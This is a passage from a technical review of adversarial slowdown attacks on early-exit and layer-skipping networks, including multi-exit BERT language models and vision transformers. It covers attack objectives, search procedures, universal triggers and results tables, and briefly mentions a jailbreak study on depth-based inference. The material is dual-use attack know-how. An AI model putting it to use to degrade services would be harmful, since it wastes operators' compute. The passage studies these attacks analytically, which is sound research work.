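| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.77 / 88% | 0.01 / 13% | 0.62 / 65% | 0.47 / 35% |
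| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.52 / 87% | 0.00 / 19% | 0.35 / 63% | 0.23 / 33% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.83 / 87% | 0.01 / 12% | 0.73 / 61% | 0.60 / 30% |
| CIFAR-10, MSDNet | 0.89 / 85% | 0.06 / 17% | 0.85 / 65% | 0.82 / 32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.39 / 57% | 0.00 / 2% | 0.31 / 47% | 0.20 / 28% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-56 | 0.25 / 51% | 0.00 / 7% | 0.25 / 25% | 0.11 / 21% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.42 / 57% | 0.02 / 6% | 0.33 / 47% | 0.21 / 27% |
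| Tiny ImageNet, MSDNet | 0.64 / 55% | 0.06 / 7% | 0.58 / 46% | 0.41 / 21% |

With a separate perturbation for each image, the attack removed nearly all the savings on all four networks, which is close to the largest slowdown their design allows. Looser thresholds, which let images exit more easily, didn't restore the savings. Even when the operator accepted an accuracy loss of up to 15 percent, efficacy under attack was at most 0.06.

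A complete attack increases compute by a smaller factor on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because early exits save less on the harder task. If VGG-16's exits are evenly spaced in compute, an efficacy of 0.77 on CIFAR-10 means that the average image used about 27 percent of the full network's compute, so a complete attack nearly quadruples the work. On Tiny ImageNet the average image already used about 65 percent, so the same attack multiplies the work by only about 1.5. For ResNet-56, the factors are about 2 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on Tiny ImageNet.

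Hong and colleagues repeated the attack with two other limits, one on the sum of the absolute pixel changes and one on their overall length. Both versions were weaker. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 kept an efficacy of 0.12 under the first limit and 0.22 under the second, and MSDNet kept 0.36 and 0.52. They suggest that these attacks are harder to optimise, but the limits were also much tighter. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 0.03, as the original attack could, gives a sum of 92 and a length of about 1.7. The new limits were 8 and 0.35. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which kind of perturbation works best for a slowdown attack.

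### Keeping the answer, or making it worse

The standard attack reduces accuracy almost to the level of guessing, although its objective does not use the correct class. An output that is flat across classes at every exit has lost most of the information about what the picture shows, and later layers can use only what remains.

An attacker may want to hurt the company that runs a model without hurting the company that uses its answers, which means adding computation while keeping the answers correct. To do this, Hong and colleagues tilted the target distribution slightly towards the correct class. With ten classes, the target might be 19 percent for the correct class and 9 percent for each of the others, so the correct class still ranks first but its confidence is far below any sensible threshold. On VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, this variant kept accuracy at 81 percent and reduced efficacy to 0.02.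 Tilting the target towards a wrong class gave 4 percent accuracy at an efficacy of 0.01. Both variants needed a longer search of 75 smaller steps.

The variant that preserves accuracy is more worrying for an operator who monitors only the quality of the answers, because a drop from 88 to 81 percent is easy to blame on a harder batch of pictures. However, this variant should fail against a patience criterion because it aims for the same top class at every exit. Hong and colleagues tested only confidence and entropy criteria.

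### One perturbation for many images

Crafting a new perturbation for each image takes more compute than it makes the victim waste, which is why the reusable versions matter. For the universal version, the set $D'$ in the formula is in principle the whole training set, but Hong and colleagues used 250 randomly drawn training images for CIFAR-10 and 200 for Tiny ImageNet, and the optimisation took 2 seconds.

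The universal perturbation was much weaker than the attack on single images. It lowered VGG-16's efficacy on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.62, which means roughly 1.6 times the compute if the exits are evenly spaced, and MSDNet's only from 0.89 to 0.85. Random noise of the same size reduced efficacy by at most about 3 percent, so the perturbation's effect did not come from its size alone. Looser thresholds reduced the slowdown, which they did not do against the attack on single images. With the 15 percent setting, VGG-16's efficacy fell only from 0.89 to 0.86, but that setting lowers accuracy on clean images by nine points.

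Hong and colleagues noticed that the universal perturbation pushed images towards a few classes. About 17 percent of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images were classified as birds, compared with about 10 percent of the clean ones. The network represents trucks and birds very differently, so they guessed that a perturbation made for a single class would work better, and it did. Averaged over ten classes, it lowered VGG-16's efficacy to 0.47 and MobileNet's to 0.60. MSDNet again resisted the attack on CIFAR-10, with an efficacy of 0.82, but on Tiny ImageNet its efficacy fell from 0.64 to 0.41.

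The reusable perturbations reduce accuracy more than they slow the network. The single-class version cut VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88 to 35 percent, and the universal version halved ResNet-56's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet without changing its efficacy. An operator would probably notice the wrong answers well before the extra compute. Hong and colleagues report no reusable perturbation that preserves accuracy, which would be hard to notice.

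Their search may also have been too short to find the best universal perturbation. It ran for 12 iterations, with a step size of 0.005 that shrank tenfold after every four. If each iteration is one step from a starting point of zero, no pixel can move by more than about 0.022, so the attack never used the full bound of 0.03. A longer search might therefore find a stronger universal perturbation than the one reported.

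### Early, middle and late layers under attack

To see how DeepSloth's effects inside the network differ from those of attacks on accuracy, Hong and colleagues plotted VGG-16's internal representations of CIFAR-10 dog pictures at the 3rd, 8th and 14th blocks. They used UMAP, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep similar items close together.

At the 3rd block, DeepSloth moved the images' representations slightly further from their clean versions than PGD and PGD-avg did. By the 8th block, PGD and PGD-avg, which attack accuracy, had moved the representations a long way, while DeepSloth's stayed closer to the clean versions. This difference persisted at the 14th block.

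This fits the two attacks' objectives. An attack on accuracy has to move a dog image into another class's region, where the exits are confident again. DeepSloth only has to keep the image out of every region where the network is confident. This takes less movement in the middle of the network, but the movement has to start early enough to get past the first exits. The plots cover one class and one network, and distances in them are only a rough guide, so they illustrate this explanation more than they test it.

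### Limits of the design

The experiments used small images, 32 by 32 pixels in CIFAR-10 and 64 by 64 in Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, the networks classified only 51 to 57 percent of images correctly even without an attack. The method does not depend on image size, but it is still unknown whether the attack would cause the maximum slowdown on large photographs, or how much compute early exits would save there for the attack to undo.

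The experiments added exits to convolutional networks published between 2014 and 2018, a type still used for multi-exit inference. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) describes image classification as the most widely studied setting for multi-exit inference, and *Adaptive AI* (2026) adds four exits to MobileNetV2, a successor of one of the networks in the DeepSloth experiments, for cameras that process images on the device. The MobileNetV2 network classified some images correctly at an early exit but incorrectly at the final one. Forcing an image through all the layers can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even if the attacker isn't trying to reduce accuracy.

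All the networks processed one image at a time, so the results do not cover batches that run until their slowest image finishes. If 10 percent of ordinary images need the whole network, a batch of 32 contains at least one of them 97 percent of the time. An attack that forced every image through the whole network would then add little to the running time, unless the software removes finished images from the batch and uses the freed capacity.

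Hong and colleagues didn't compare DeepSloth with the simplest alternative, sending naturally hard pictures, although they note that some ordinary inputs need the full depth. An attacker who chooses the inputs can collect such pictures without knowing the weights, and each one causes the same worst case as a perturbed picture. The perturbation is needed to slow the processing of a particular image, usually somebody else's, without visibly changing it. This is the compromised-camera scenario, which requires more of the attacker than sending requests does.

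Full access is a strong assumption as well. Perturbations that Hong and colleagues crafted on a substitute network did considerably less damage.

### Later attacks on image networks

Few researchers have since attacked early-exit image classifiers through the input alone. Of the 19 input attacks in the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, only DeepSloth targets multi-exit image networks. The survey's other two attacks on such networks tamper with training instead.

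The main addition since then is *Energy attack method for adaptive multi-exit neural networks* (Du, Sha and Peng, 2025). According to Gu and colleagues, this attack both maximises energy use and minimises confidence, and it remains effective when the attacker has only partial knowledge of the network. The two aims largely coincide in a network that exits on confidence, because low confidence keeps the network computing, and DeepSloth's uniform target already lowers confidence at every exit. The attack's success with partial knowledge is therefore probably the more important extension.

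Other recent work attacks the exits for purposes other than slowdown. *Weaponizing the Exit* manipulates where images leave a classifier to leak private information about the input, so the attacker can benefit even if the delay does no harm. *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* (2025) concerns accuracy, and shows that attacking a fixed set of exits can make a defence look stronger than it is, because the network may use other exits. DeepSloth is less exposed to this problem, since a perturbation that flattens the output at every exit also gets past any subset of them, as long as the thresholds stay the same.

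Most of the later attacks on early exits that Gu and colleagues describe target language models.

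## Full-access experiments on language models with early exits

The language models in these experiments are versions of BERT, a 12-layer model, and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, with a small classifier after each layer. They classify short texts from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks are to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two texts mean the same (MRPC and QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) or whether one statement follows from another (RTE and MNLI). MNLI has three classes and the others have two.

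### Searching over words

Because words are discrete, the attacker uses the gradient only to estimate which replacements are worth trying. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker with full access can calculate how a shift in those numbers would change the loss. If $E(s)$ is the embedding of the current word and $E(t)$ that of a possible replacement, the loss changes by roughly

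$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \big(E(t)-E(s)\big)\cdot\nabla_{E(s)}\mathcal{L}.$$

This estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two words. That assumption may be badly wrong over such a distance, so the attacker still has to run the model on each promising candidate.

Text attacks also need a different limit on changes than image attacks, because a reader can see every substituted word. SAME, the attack in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), alters at most 10 percent of the words. WAFFLE, the attack in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson and colleagues), replaces words only with near-synonyms of the same part of speech, and a separate model must rate the new sentence as similar to the original.

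Neither limit guarantees that the right answer stays the same. In one of Coalson and colleagues' examples from CoLA, changing the form of a pronoun makes the model run past all 11 early exits and switches its answer from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". The new sentence is ungrammatical, so the new answer is correct, though they call it a misclassification. Accuracy figures for attacked text therefore probably overstate the number of errors, especially on CoLA.

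### SAME: flat outputs and alternating classes

SAME combines two losses, one for each kind of exit criterion. The first flattens the output at every exit, as DeepSloth does. The second targets the patience criterion by giving each exit $i$ a target class $h_i$ that differs from the previous exit's target:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} \text{the top class at exit } i, & \text{if it differs from } h_{i-1},\\ \text{the second-ranked class at exit } i, & \text{if the top class equals } h_{i-1}. \end{cases}$$

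The sequence of targets starts from the first classifier's prediction on the original text, $h_0$. With two classes, the targets alternate. With three or more, the attacker targets whichever different class is easiest to make the top prediction.

A patience criterion can fail with much less disagreement than this. Suppose a 12-layer model has a patience of 6. If the top class changes just once, at the sixth or seventh classifier, no run of seven matching classifiers can finish before the last layer, so the model runs all 12 layers.

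The two losses partly conflict. The second is lowest when each exit is certain of its target class, and a certain exit satisfies an entropy criterion. An exit that gives 55 percent to one class, followed by an exit that gives 55 percent to the other, would defeat both criteria. Chen and colleagues balance the losses with a weight $\lambda$, and also weight each layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_i w_i\big(\lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{\,i}_{\text{flat}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}^{\,i}_{\text{patience}}\big), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}\alpha, & i<e,\\ \beta^{\,i-e}, & i\ge e.\end{cases}$$

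Here $e$ is the layer at which the current text exits, and it changes during the search. Layers that the text already passes through keep a constant weight, and the weights of later layers grow exponentially. With $\beta = 2$ and an exit at layer 3, layer 3 has a weight of 1 and layer 12 a weight of 512. This puts most of the weight on the last layers, although the attacker first has to get past layer 3.

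The last step of the search makes up for this because it doesn't use the loss. In each round, SAME uses the gradient to find the most influential words and generates 100 altered texts. The character version swaps, inserts or deletes letters or substitutes look-alike ones, and the word version replaces whole words. SAME discards texts that exceed the 10 percent limit, then starts the next round from the five that actually exit latest. Running 100 candidates through the model takes dozens of times more compute than one use of the finished text can waste.

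### What SAME removes

Chen and colleagues attacked BERT and RoBERTa models that use an entropy criterion, and BERT and ALBERT models that use a patience criterion. They set the thresholds so that early exits lowered the task score by at most 2 percent, or 4 percent in a looser setting. For the 2 percent setting, the table shows the speed-up over running all the layers. Each cell lists it with no attack, then under TextFooler, a widely used attack on accuracy that replaces important words with synonyms, then under the word version of SAME.

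| Criterion and model | SST-2 | CoLA | MRPC | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, BERT | 2.40 / 1.83 / 1.10 | 1.36 / 1.29 / 1.02 | 1.51 / 1.30 / 1.02 | 1.66 / 1.41 / 1.12 |
| Entropy, RoBERTa | 2.31 / 2.09 / 1.63 | 1.29 / 1.21 / 1.01 | 1.63 / 1.52 / 1.39 | 1.48 / 1.36 / 1.23 |
| Patience, BERT | 1.66 / 1.37 / 1.05 | 1.19 / 1.05 / 1.00 | 1.66 / 1.26 / 1.04 | 1.58 / 1.26 / 1.10 |
| Patience, ALBERT | 2.67 / 2.12 / 1.26 | 1.63 / 1.41 / 1.05 | 2.03 / 1.47 / 1.10 | 1.97 / 1.47 / 1.28 |

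Across all tasks, SAME removed about 75 percent of the gain from early exits under the entropy criterion and 85 percent under the patience criterion. The looser setting gave nearly the same figures.

For BERT with an entropy criterion, SAME removed more than 90 percent of the compute savings from early exits on both SST-2 and CoLA. On SST-2, the average number of layers used per text rose from 5 to about 11, an amplification factor of 2.2, and the share of texts that needed at least 11 layers rose from 3 to 77 percent. On CoLA, where early exits had saved less before the attack, the factor was 1.3.

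The attacks slowed RoBERTa less than BERT on every task in the table except CoLA. Chen and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's longer training on more text. They also report that character changes work better against entropy criteria and word changes against patience criteria. This is only a loose tendency in their results, since word changes slowed the entropy-based BERT more than character changes did on SST-2 and QQP.

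SAME also lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 90 to 64 percent for BERT with an entropy exit criterion. When Chen and colleagues changed the search to aim for wrong answers as well as slowdown, accuracy fell to 24 percent and the slowdown stayed the same.

This result weakens an argument for patience-based exits. Zhou and colleagues had reported that their patience-based ALBERT withstood more than three times as many TextFooler attacks as the original model on two inference tasks, and twice as many on Yelp reviews. They attributed this to the attacker having to fool several classifiers at once. Under SAME, accuracy fell by similar amounts with both exit criteria. Chen and colleagues point out that when the classifiers disagree, most texts run to the last layer, where a single classifier gives the answer, so the model loses both the protection of several classifiers and the saving in compute.

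### WAFFLE against three exit criteria

Coalson and colleagues built WAFFLE by giving existing text attacks a new score to maximise. For a text $x'$, a model with $K$ exits and a task with $N$ classes, the score is

$$s(x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{N-1}\,\big\|F_i(x')-\bar y\big\|_1\right),$$

where $F_i(x')$ is the list of class probabilities at exit $i$, $\bar y$ is the even distribution, and the double bars add up the absolute differences between them. The paper prints a plain sum over exits, but describes a score that never exceeds 1, which requires the average. With two classes, an exit that is 95 percent confident contributes 0.1 to this average and one that is 55 percent confident contributes 0.9.

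The main version adapts TextFooler. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion raises the score. Then it works down the list, trying synonyms for each word. If any synonym lifts the score above a preset threshold, it keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it makes the highest-scoring replacement and moves on to the next word. Another version adapts A2T, a faster attack that uses gradients.

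Coalson and colleagues call the TextFooler version black-box because it needs no gradients. But the attack's score uses the probabilities at every exit, including those after the point where the model would have stopped. A service that returns only its final answer would not reveal these probabilities, so in this form the attack still needs close to full access.

The experiments covered three designs. DeeBERT decides when to exit based on entropy. PABEE, the patience method of Zhou and colleagues, was run with a patience of 6. PastFuture combines the predictions of the exits so far with estimates of what later exits will predict. The table covers the four tasks on which all three designs have results, and each cell gives efficacy, then accuracy.

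| Design and attack | RTE | MRPC | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT, none | 0.34 / 63% | 0.35 / 82% | 0.35 / 88% | 0.36 / 92% |
| DeeBERT, TextFooler | 0.32 / 48% | 0.32 / 75% | 0.33 / 78% | 0.40 / 67% |
| DeeBERT, WAFFLE | 0.11 / 51% | 0.09 / 61% | 0.10 / 62% | 0.22 / 69% |
| PABEE, none | 0.24 / 79% | 0.32 / 87% | 0.31 / 91% | 0.37 / 92% |
| PABEE, TextFooler | 0.22 / 34% | 0.21 / 37% | 0.18 / 33% | 0.27 / 31% |
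| PABEE, WAFFLE | 0.09 / 57% | 0.08 / 47% | 0.06 / 51% | 0.17 / 67% |
| PastFuture, none | 0.52 / 74% | 0.50 / 88% | 0.50 / 92% | 0.52 / 92% |
| PastFuture, TextFooler | 0.46 / 41% | 0.24 / 36% | 0.19 / 52% | 0.35 / 50% |
| PastFuture, WAFFLE | 0.17 / 51% | 0.15 / 42% | 0.07 / 58% | 0.25 / 64% |

A 12-layer model that never exits early scores about 0.04 on this measure, not 0, so several of these attacks came close to the worst case. Assuming each layer takes the same amount of compute, WAFFLE's amplification factors on QNLI were about 1.4 for DeeBERT, 1.3 for PABEE and 1.8 for PastFuture. *Researchers Audit the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models to Adversarial Slowdown*, an Oregon State University poster on the same work, reports an average efficacy loss of 70 percent.

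WAFFLE removed most of PABEE's computational savings by flattening the outputs, even though its objective has no term for disagreement between exits. Flat outputs can still favour the same class at every layer, but the top class presumably changes easily when its lead is tiny.

Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex criteria are more vulnerable, and rank PastFuture as the most vulnerable, followed by PABEE and then DeeBERT. PastFuture did lose the most efficacy, partly because its efficacy was highest before the attack. The order of the other two is doubtful. DeeBERT and PABEE each lost 0.22 on average on the five tasks they were both tested on, and they use different underlying models. Chen and colleagues, who tested both criteria on BERT, found them equally vulnerable. In their poster, Coalson and colleagues also infer that better models cannot solve the problem, which is hard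 to reconcile with RoBERTa's greater resistance to SAME.

Coalson and colleagues also looked for a universal trigger, a word that slows the model when placed in front of any text. They tried 1,000 random words from BERT's vocabulary on a tenth of the SST-2 test sentences and kept the one that caused the largest slowdown. On the whole test set, this word lowered efficacy by 9 percent and accuracy by 14 percent. Repeating the word three times lowered efficacy by 18 percent and accuracy by 3 percent. These slowdowns are much smaller than those from WAFFLE's tailored texts, but the search covered only single words from a small part of the vocabulary, so a longer search might find stronger triggers.

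### Which changes slow a model

In 100 texts from MNLI and QQP attacked with WAFFLE, Coalson and colleagues found no relationship between the percentage of words changed and the number of extra layers the model used.

Coalson and colleagues then looked for patterns in the changes the attack made. Of 100 texts that slowed DeeBERT on QQP, 84 had a subject that did not agree with its verb, often because the attack had turned another kind of word into a verb or removed the verb. In 31, the attack had changed the name of a person, place or organisation. They suggest that BERT becomes less sure of its answer because such sentences fall outside what it saw in training.

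However, texts from the unmodified attacks on accuracy had much the same bad grammar and changed names but caused little slowdown, so these features cannot be enough to slow a model. Coalson and colleagues propose that both kinds of attack produce unfamiliar text, but that ordinary attacks make the model confident in a wrong answer, while WAFFLE lowers its confidence in every answer. This matches the explanation for why attacks on accuracy leave image networks' exits working, but the analysis did not compare the confidence at each exit under the two kinds of attack.

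Confident mistakes are common at early exits even without an attacker. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) examined the 24-layer BERT-large on ordinary QNLI questions. At the fourth layer, the model assigned a probability above 70 percent to the wrong class on about 12 percent of the samples. An attack that causes more of these mistakes makes the model finish sooner.

### Whether ordinary attacks delay exits too

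Coalson and colleagues conclude that attacks on accuracy cause little slowdown, as do Chen and colleagues. However, Gu and colleagues report that a later study, *Understanding, Uncovering, and Mitigating the Causes of Inference Slowdown for Language Models* (Varma, Numanoglu and colleagues, 2024), found that TextFooler and two similar attacks, PWWS and BAE, also delay exits in multi-exit BERT models. Varma and colleagues attribute the delay to confidence oscillating from layer to layer on attacked text, and they also report circumstances in which slowdown does not occur.

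Oscillation would affect the exit criteria differently. An entropy criterion needs only one exit with low enough entropy, so oscillation delays the answer only while every peak in confidence stays below the threshold. Under patience, each change of the top class resets the count. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On BERT, in the 2 percent setting, TextFooler removed a larger share of the speed-up under patience than under entropy on seven of the eight tasks. PastFuture, which also relies on several exits, lost more than half its efficacy to TextFooler on three of the five tasks that Coalson and colleagues tested. They attribute this to PastFuture's sensitivity rather than the strength of the attack, but the model would run the extra layers either way. On four of the five tasks, plain TextFooler slowed PastFuture more than the gradient-based version of WAFFLE did.

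The effect of an attack also depends on the task. On BERT with an entropy criterion, TextFooler removed half of the speed-up on MNLI but only 7 percent on QQP. An attack called HotFlip made RoBERTa three times faster on QQP than on clean text.

Averages don't show the whole effect, because an ordinary attack can make some texts exit earlier and others later. When A2T attacked RoBERTa on QQP, the average speed-up rose slightly, from 2.09 to 2.15, but the share of texts that needed at least 11 layers rose from 2.3 to 6.5 percent. Whether a study would find a slowdown here therefore depends on whether it counts delayed texts or averages over all texts.

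Differences in criterion, task and metric do not fully explain why the two teams' results differ. Both ran TextFooler against BERT on QNLI with an entropy criterion, but the attack increased the model's computation by 18 percent in Chen and colleagues' experiment and by about 3 percent in Coalson and colleagues'. The teams set their thresholds differently, and Chen and colleagues say they adapted the earlier attacks to the slowdown setting, which may have made those attacks more effective at slowing the model.

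The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large an effect has to be to count. Chen and colleagues include TextFooler among the attacks that "cannot harm the model efficiency much", but on SST-2 it increases BERT's compute by 31 percent. Ordinary attacks on accuracy do slow many language models, sometimes substantially, but an attacker cannot rely on them to do so, and they usually slow models less than attacks designed to delay exits.

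### Exits for each generated token

All of these experiments concern models that give one answer per text. A generative model with early exits can run a different number of layers for each token it writes, and nobody seems to have measured how much extra compute an attacker could force it to use. The 2026 catalogue by Gu and colleagues lists SAME, WAFFLE and SlowBERT, another attack on multi-exit BERT, but no attack made specifically for per-token exits. One entry from 2025 covers early exit together with token pruning and mixture-of-experts models. The older survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues lists no attack on per-token exits either, but it also omits WAFFLE and SlowBERT, so this is weak evidence that none exists. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, attacked generative models with exits,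 but their goal was to obtain harmful answers, and the compute budget set the depth in advance.

The attack would face a difficulty that SAME and WAFFLE did not, because the attacker writes only the prompt, and the model writes the tokens whose exits the attacker wants to block. The model's predictions would have to stay uncertain at every early exit for hundreds of tokens in a row. An attacker who can choose the whole prompt might not need to alter any words, since asking for text that is hard to predict could have the same effect.

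Early exits saved little compute on the unmodified models that Wei and colleagues tested, so such an attack could raise compute to at most about 1.08 times the usual amount. With the trained exit layer in the *River-LLM* experiment, the limit would be about 3.3 times.

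## Full-access experiments on networks that skip layers, tokens or experts

A network that skips parts of itself has a separate gate for each optional block, channel or token, whereas an early-exit network only controls when computation stops. Typically a small gating network gives gate $i$ a score $G_i$ between 0 and 1, and the optional part runs if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, often 0.5. An attacker with full access can calculate how each pixel affects each score and change the input to increase compute, which means raising the scores of most gates but lowering those that switch tokens off.

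### Opening the gates of an image network

Haque, Chauhan and colleagues (2020), in *ILFO*, published the first attack of this kind. It uses the network's intermediate outputs as a stand-in for its energy use. In simplified form, the attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\|x'-x\|_2^2 \;-\; \sum_i \min\big(G_i(x'),\,\tau\big),$$

where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one. The first term keeps the change small, and the weight $\gamma$ sets how much that matters. The second term rewards a higher score at each closed gate until the gate opens, and gives nothing beyond that. DeepSloth sets a hard limit on the change to each pixel, whereas this loss trades the size of the change against the number of open gates.

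The usual targets are SkipNet, which skips whole blocks of layers, and SACT, which can stop early within each group of layers. The ILFO attack restored on average 81 percent of the operations that SkipNet saved on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 91 percent of those that SACT saved. It restored only 47 percent against SkipNet+HRL, a version of SkipNet that learns to skip more through reinforcement learning.

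In *GradAuto* (2022), Pan, Zheng and colleagues traced this shortfall to the direction and size of the gradient. The direction is a problem because all the gates depend on the same image, so a pixel change that raises one gate's score can lower another's. ILFO's loss leaves out gates that are already open, so they can close again. Pan and colleagues plotted one search in which gate 1 fell below the threshold just as gate 2 rose above it. Rewarding further increases in the scores of open gates didn't solve the problem, because it uses up the permitted change on gates that cannot add any more compute.

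GradAuto instead calculates two gradients, $g_C$ for the closed gates and $g_F$ for the open ones. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of $g_C$:

$$g_C' = g_C - \frac{\langle g_C, g_F\rangle}{\|g_F\|_2^2}\,g_F.$$

With $g_F = (1, 0)$ and $g_C = (-1, 2)$, the result is $(0, 2)$. A small step in this direction still helps open the closed gates and leaves the combined score of the open gates unchanged. Individual open gates can close, however, because $g_F$ sums over all of them. GradAuto applies this correction only late in the search.

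The size of the gradient is also a problem. It can jump when a gate opens, because a new layer joins the computation. It almost vanishes when a gate is firmly closed, because the function that maps a raw score to the range from 0 to 1 is nearly flat there. The function's slope is 0.25 at a raw score of 0 and 0.0066 at −5. GradAuto divides the loss by the length of its gradient, so the gradient has the same length at every step.

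On SkipNet+HRL, correcting the direction alone raised the recovered share from 47 to 52 percent. Correcting the size alone raised it to 87 percent, and correcting both raised it to 89 percent. So conflict between gates explains only a small part of ILFO's weakness. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022) describes a related difficulty for attacks on accuracy. The gradient is computed for the network's structure at one step, but taking that step may change which parts run at the next.

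The recovered share is a poor guide to the added work. If a network normally saves a share $s$ of its operations and an attack recovers a share $r$ of that saving, the amplification factor is

$$1 + \frac{r\,s}{1-s}.$$

The table applies this to the ImageNet results. ManiDP, the third network, drops channels, which are the parallel feature maps within a layer.

| Network | Operations normally saved | Recovered by ILFO | Recovered by GradAuto | Factor under GradAuto |
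|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet | 15% | 81% | 100% | 1.18 |
| SkipNet+HRL | 30% | 47% | 89% | 1.38 |
| ManiDP | 49% | 86% | 100% | 1.96 |

GradAuto defeats SkipNet's gates completely, yet adds only 18 percent to the work. ILFO's partial success against SkipNet+HRL adds 20 percent.

*GradMDM* (Pan, Foo and colleagues, 2023) replaced the correction for size with a loss that raises each gate's score to the fourth power, which concentrates the effort on gates that are nearly open. With a threshold of 0.5, a gate scoring 0.4 gets 64 times as much weight as one scoring 0.1. GradMDM recovered about 99 percent of the savings on SkipNet, SACT and ManiDP, but only 73 percent on SkipNet+HRL, where GradAuto had reported 87 percent at the same visibility. The GradMDM experiments compare the attack with ILFO and DeepSloth, but not with GradAuto.

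SkipNet+HRL resisted the attacks better on small images. GradMDM restored 30 percent of the computation the network normally saves on CIFAR-10 and 25 percent on CIFAR-100, while ILFO restored 5 and 6 percent. Full access to a network therefore does not guarantee a slowdown close to the maximum.

GradMDM also lowers accuracy unless the attacker takes steps to preserve it. It cut SkipNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5 to 36.2 percent. When Pan and colleagues added a loss term to preserve the classification, accuracy returned to 77.5 percent and the attack still restored 99.3 percent of the computation that SkipNet had saved. The same happened on SACT, and nearly the same on SkipNet+HRL.

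The changes to the images are tiny, perhaps too small to survive outside the laboratory. GradAuto's main result on SkipNet+HRL corresponds to a typical change of about half a step on the 255-step brightness scale. At its least visible setting, GradAuto recovered 71 percent with a typical change of about 0.03 steps. Ordinary image files store whole steps, so rounding would erase nearly all of a change that small. The attacker would probably have to pass unrounded numbers directly to the network.

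All three attacks need the weights. EREBA, which Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list as a black-box attack, instead maximises an estimate of the network's energy use.

### Keeping every token in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 tokens, plus one used to classify the image. Each layer compares every token with every other, so the compute for those comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. Several designs save compute by dropping tokens that contribute little, such as patches of plain background.

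*DeSparsify* (Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) attacks three of these designs. All the attacks use DeepSloth's gradient procedure but let each pixel value change by up to 16 brightness steps, twice DeepSloth's limit. Each attack's loss includes a term for keeping the model's original classification, and the rest of the loss depends on how the design chooses its tokens.

ATS gives each token a share of importance, with shares summing to 1, then samples tokens at evenly spaced points along the running total. A token sampled several times counts once. Suppose four tokens have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the sampling points are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The first three points fall on the first token and the last falls on the third, so ATS keeps two tokens. With equal shares of 0.25, each point falls on a different token and ATS keeps all four. The attack therefore pushes the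 shares towards equality in every layer.

AdaViT has a small decision network in nearly every layer that switches tokens, blocks and parts of the attention calculation on or off. The attack pushes all these decisions towards "on". A-ViT gives each token a halting score at each layer and drops the token when its scores add up to almost 1. The attack on A-ViT pushes the scores towards zero.

The table gives billions of operations per image, then accuracy, on ImageNet for DeiT-s, a small vision transformer. Without token dropping, the model uses 4.6 billion operations per image.

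| Design | No attack | One image | All images | Patch in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 3.09 / 88.5% | 4.20 / 88.2% | 3.31 / 84.4% | 3.68 / 4.6% |
| AdaViT | 2.25 / 83.6% | 3.27 / 82.5% | 2.71 / 77.6% | 3.00 / 20.0% |
| A-ViT | 3.57 / 92.8% | 4.60 / 91.8% | 3.85 / 85.6% | 4.60 / 71.0% |

In their introduction, Yehezkel and colleagues say the attack increased ATS's operations by 74 percent. The counts in the table show an increase of 36 percent, and 74 percent is the share of ATS's saving that the attack removed. The attack removed 44 percent of AdaViT's saving and increased its operations by 45 percent. It removed all of A-ViT's saving and increased its operations by 29 percent. Yehezkel and colleagues call A-ViT the most vulnerable of the three for that reason, but measured by added operations, it is the least affected and AdaViT is the most.

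The attack on AdaViT did not reach the maximum compute because AdaViT uses no tokens in layers 4, 10 and 12, even on clean images, and the attack could not change that. In the other layers, it made the model keep nearly all the tokens.

Images that normally need little compute were the easiest to attack. Under ATS, the attack raised the compute for images that normally took about 2.7 billion operations to 4.2 billion, but for those that took 3.3 billion it rose only to 3.9 billion. This could matter for a system that schedules its work assuming that plain scenes are quick to process.

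The perturbations designed to work on all images undid a quarter or less of the compute savings. The corner patch undid more, but it covers 8 percent of the image, its pixels can take any value, and it ruined accuracy on two of the three designs.

SlowFormer also uses a patch, which the attacker optimises once and pastes at the same place on every image. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026), the patch raised operations to 4.6 billion on A-ViT, 4.0 billion on ATS and 3.2 billion on AdaViT, slightly more than DeSparsify's patch did on ATS and AdaViT. Accuracy fell by 77 to 78 percentage points on all three. An attacker could print a patch and place it in front of a camera, which is hard to do with a faint change to every pixel. But an operator who watches the answers would notice that almost all of them were wrong.

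### Skimmed words, solver steps and number formats

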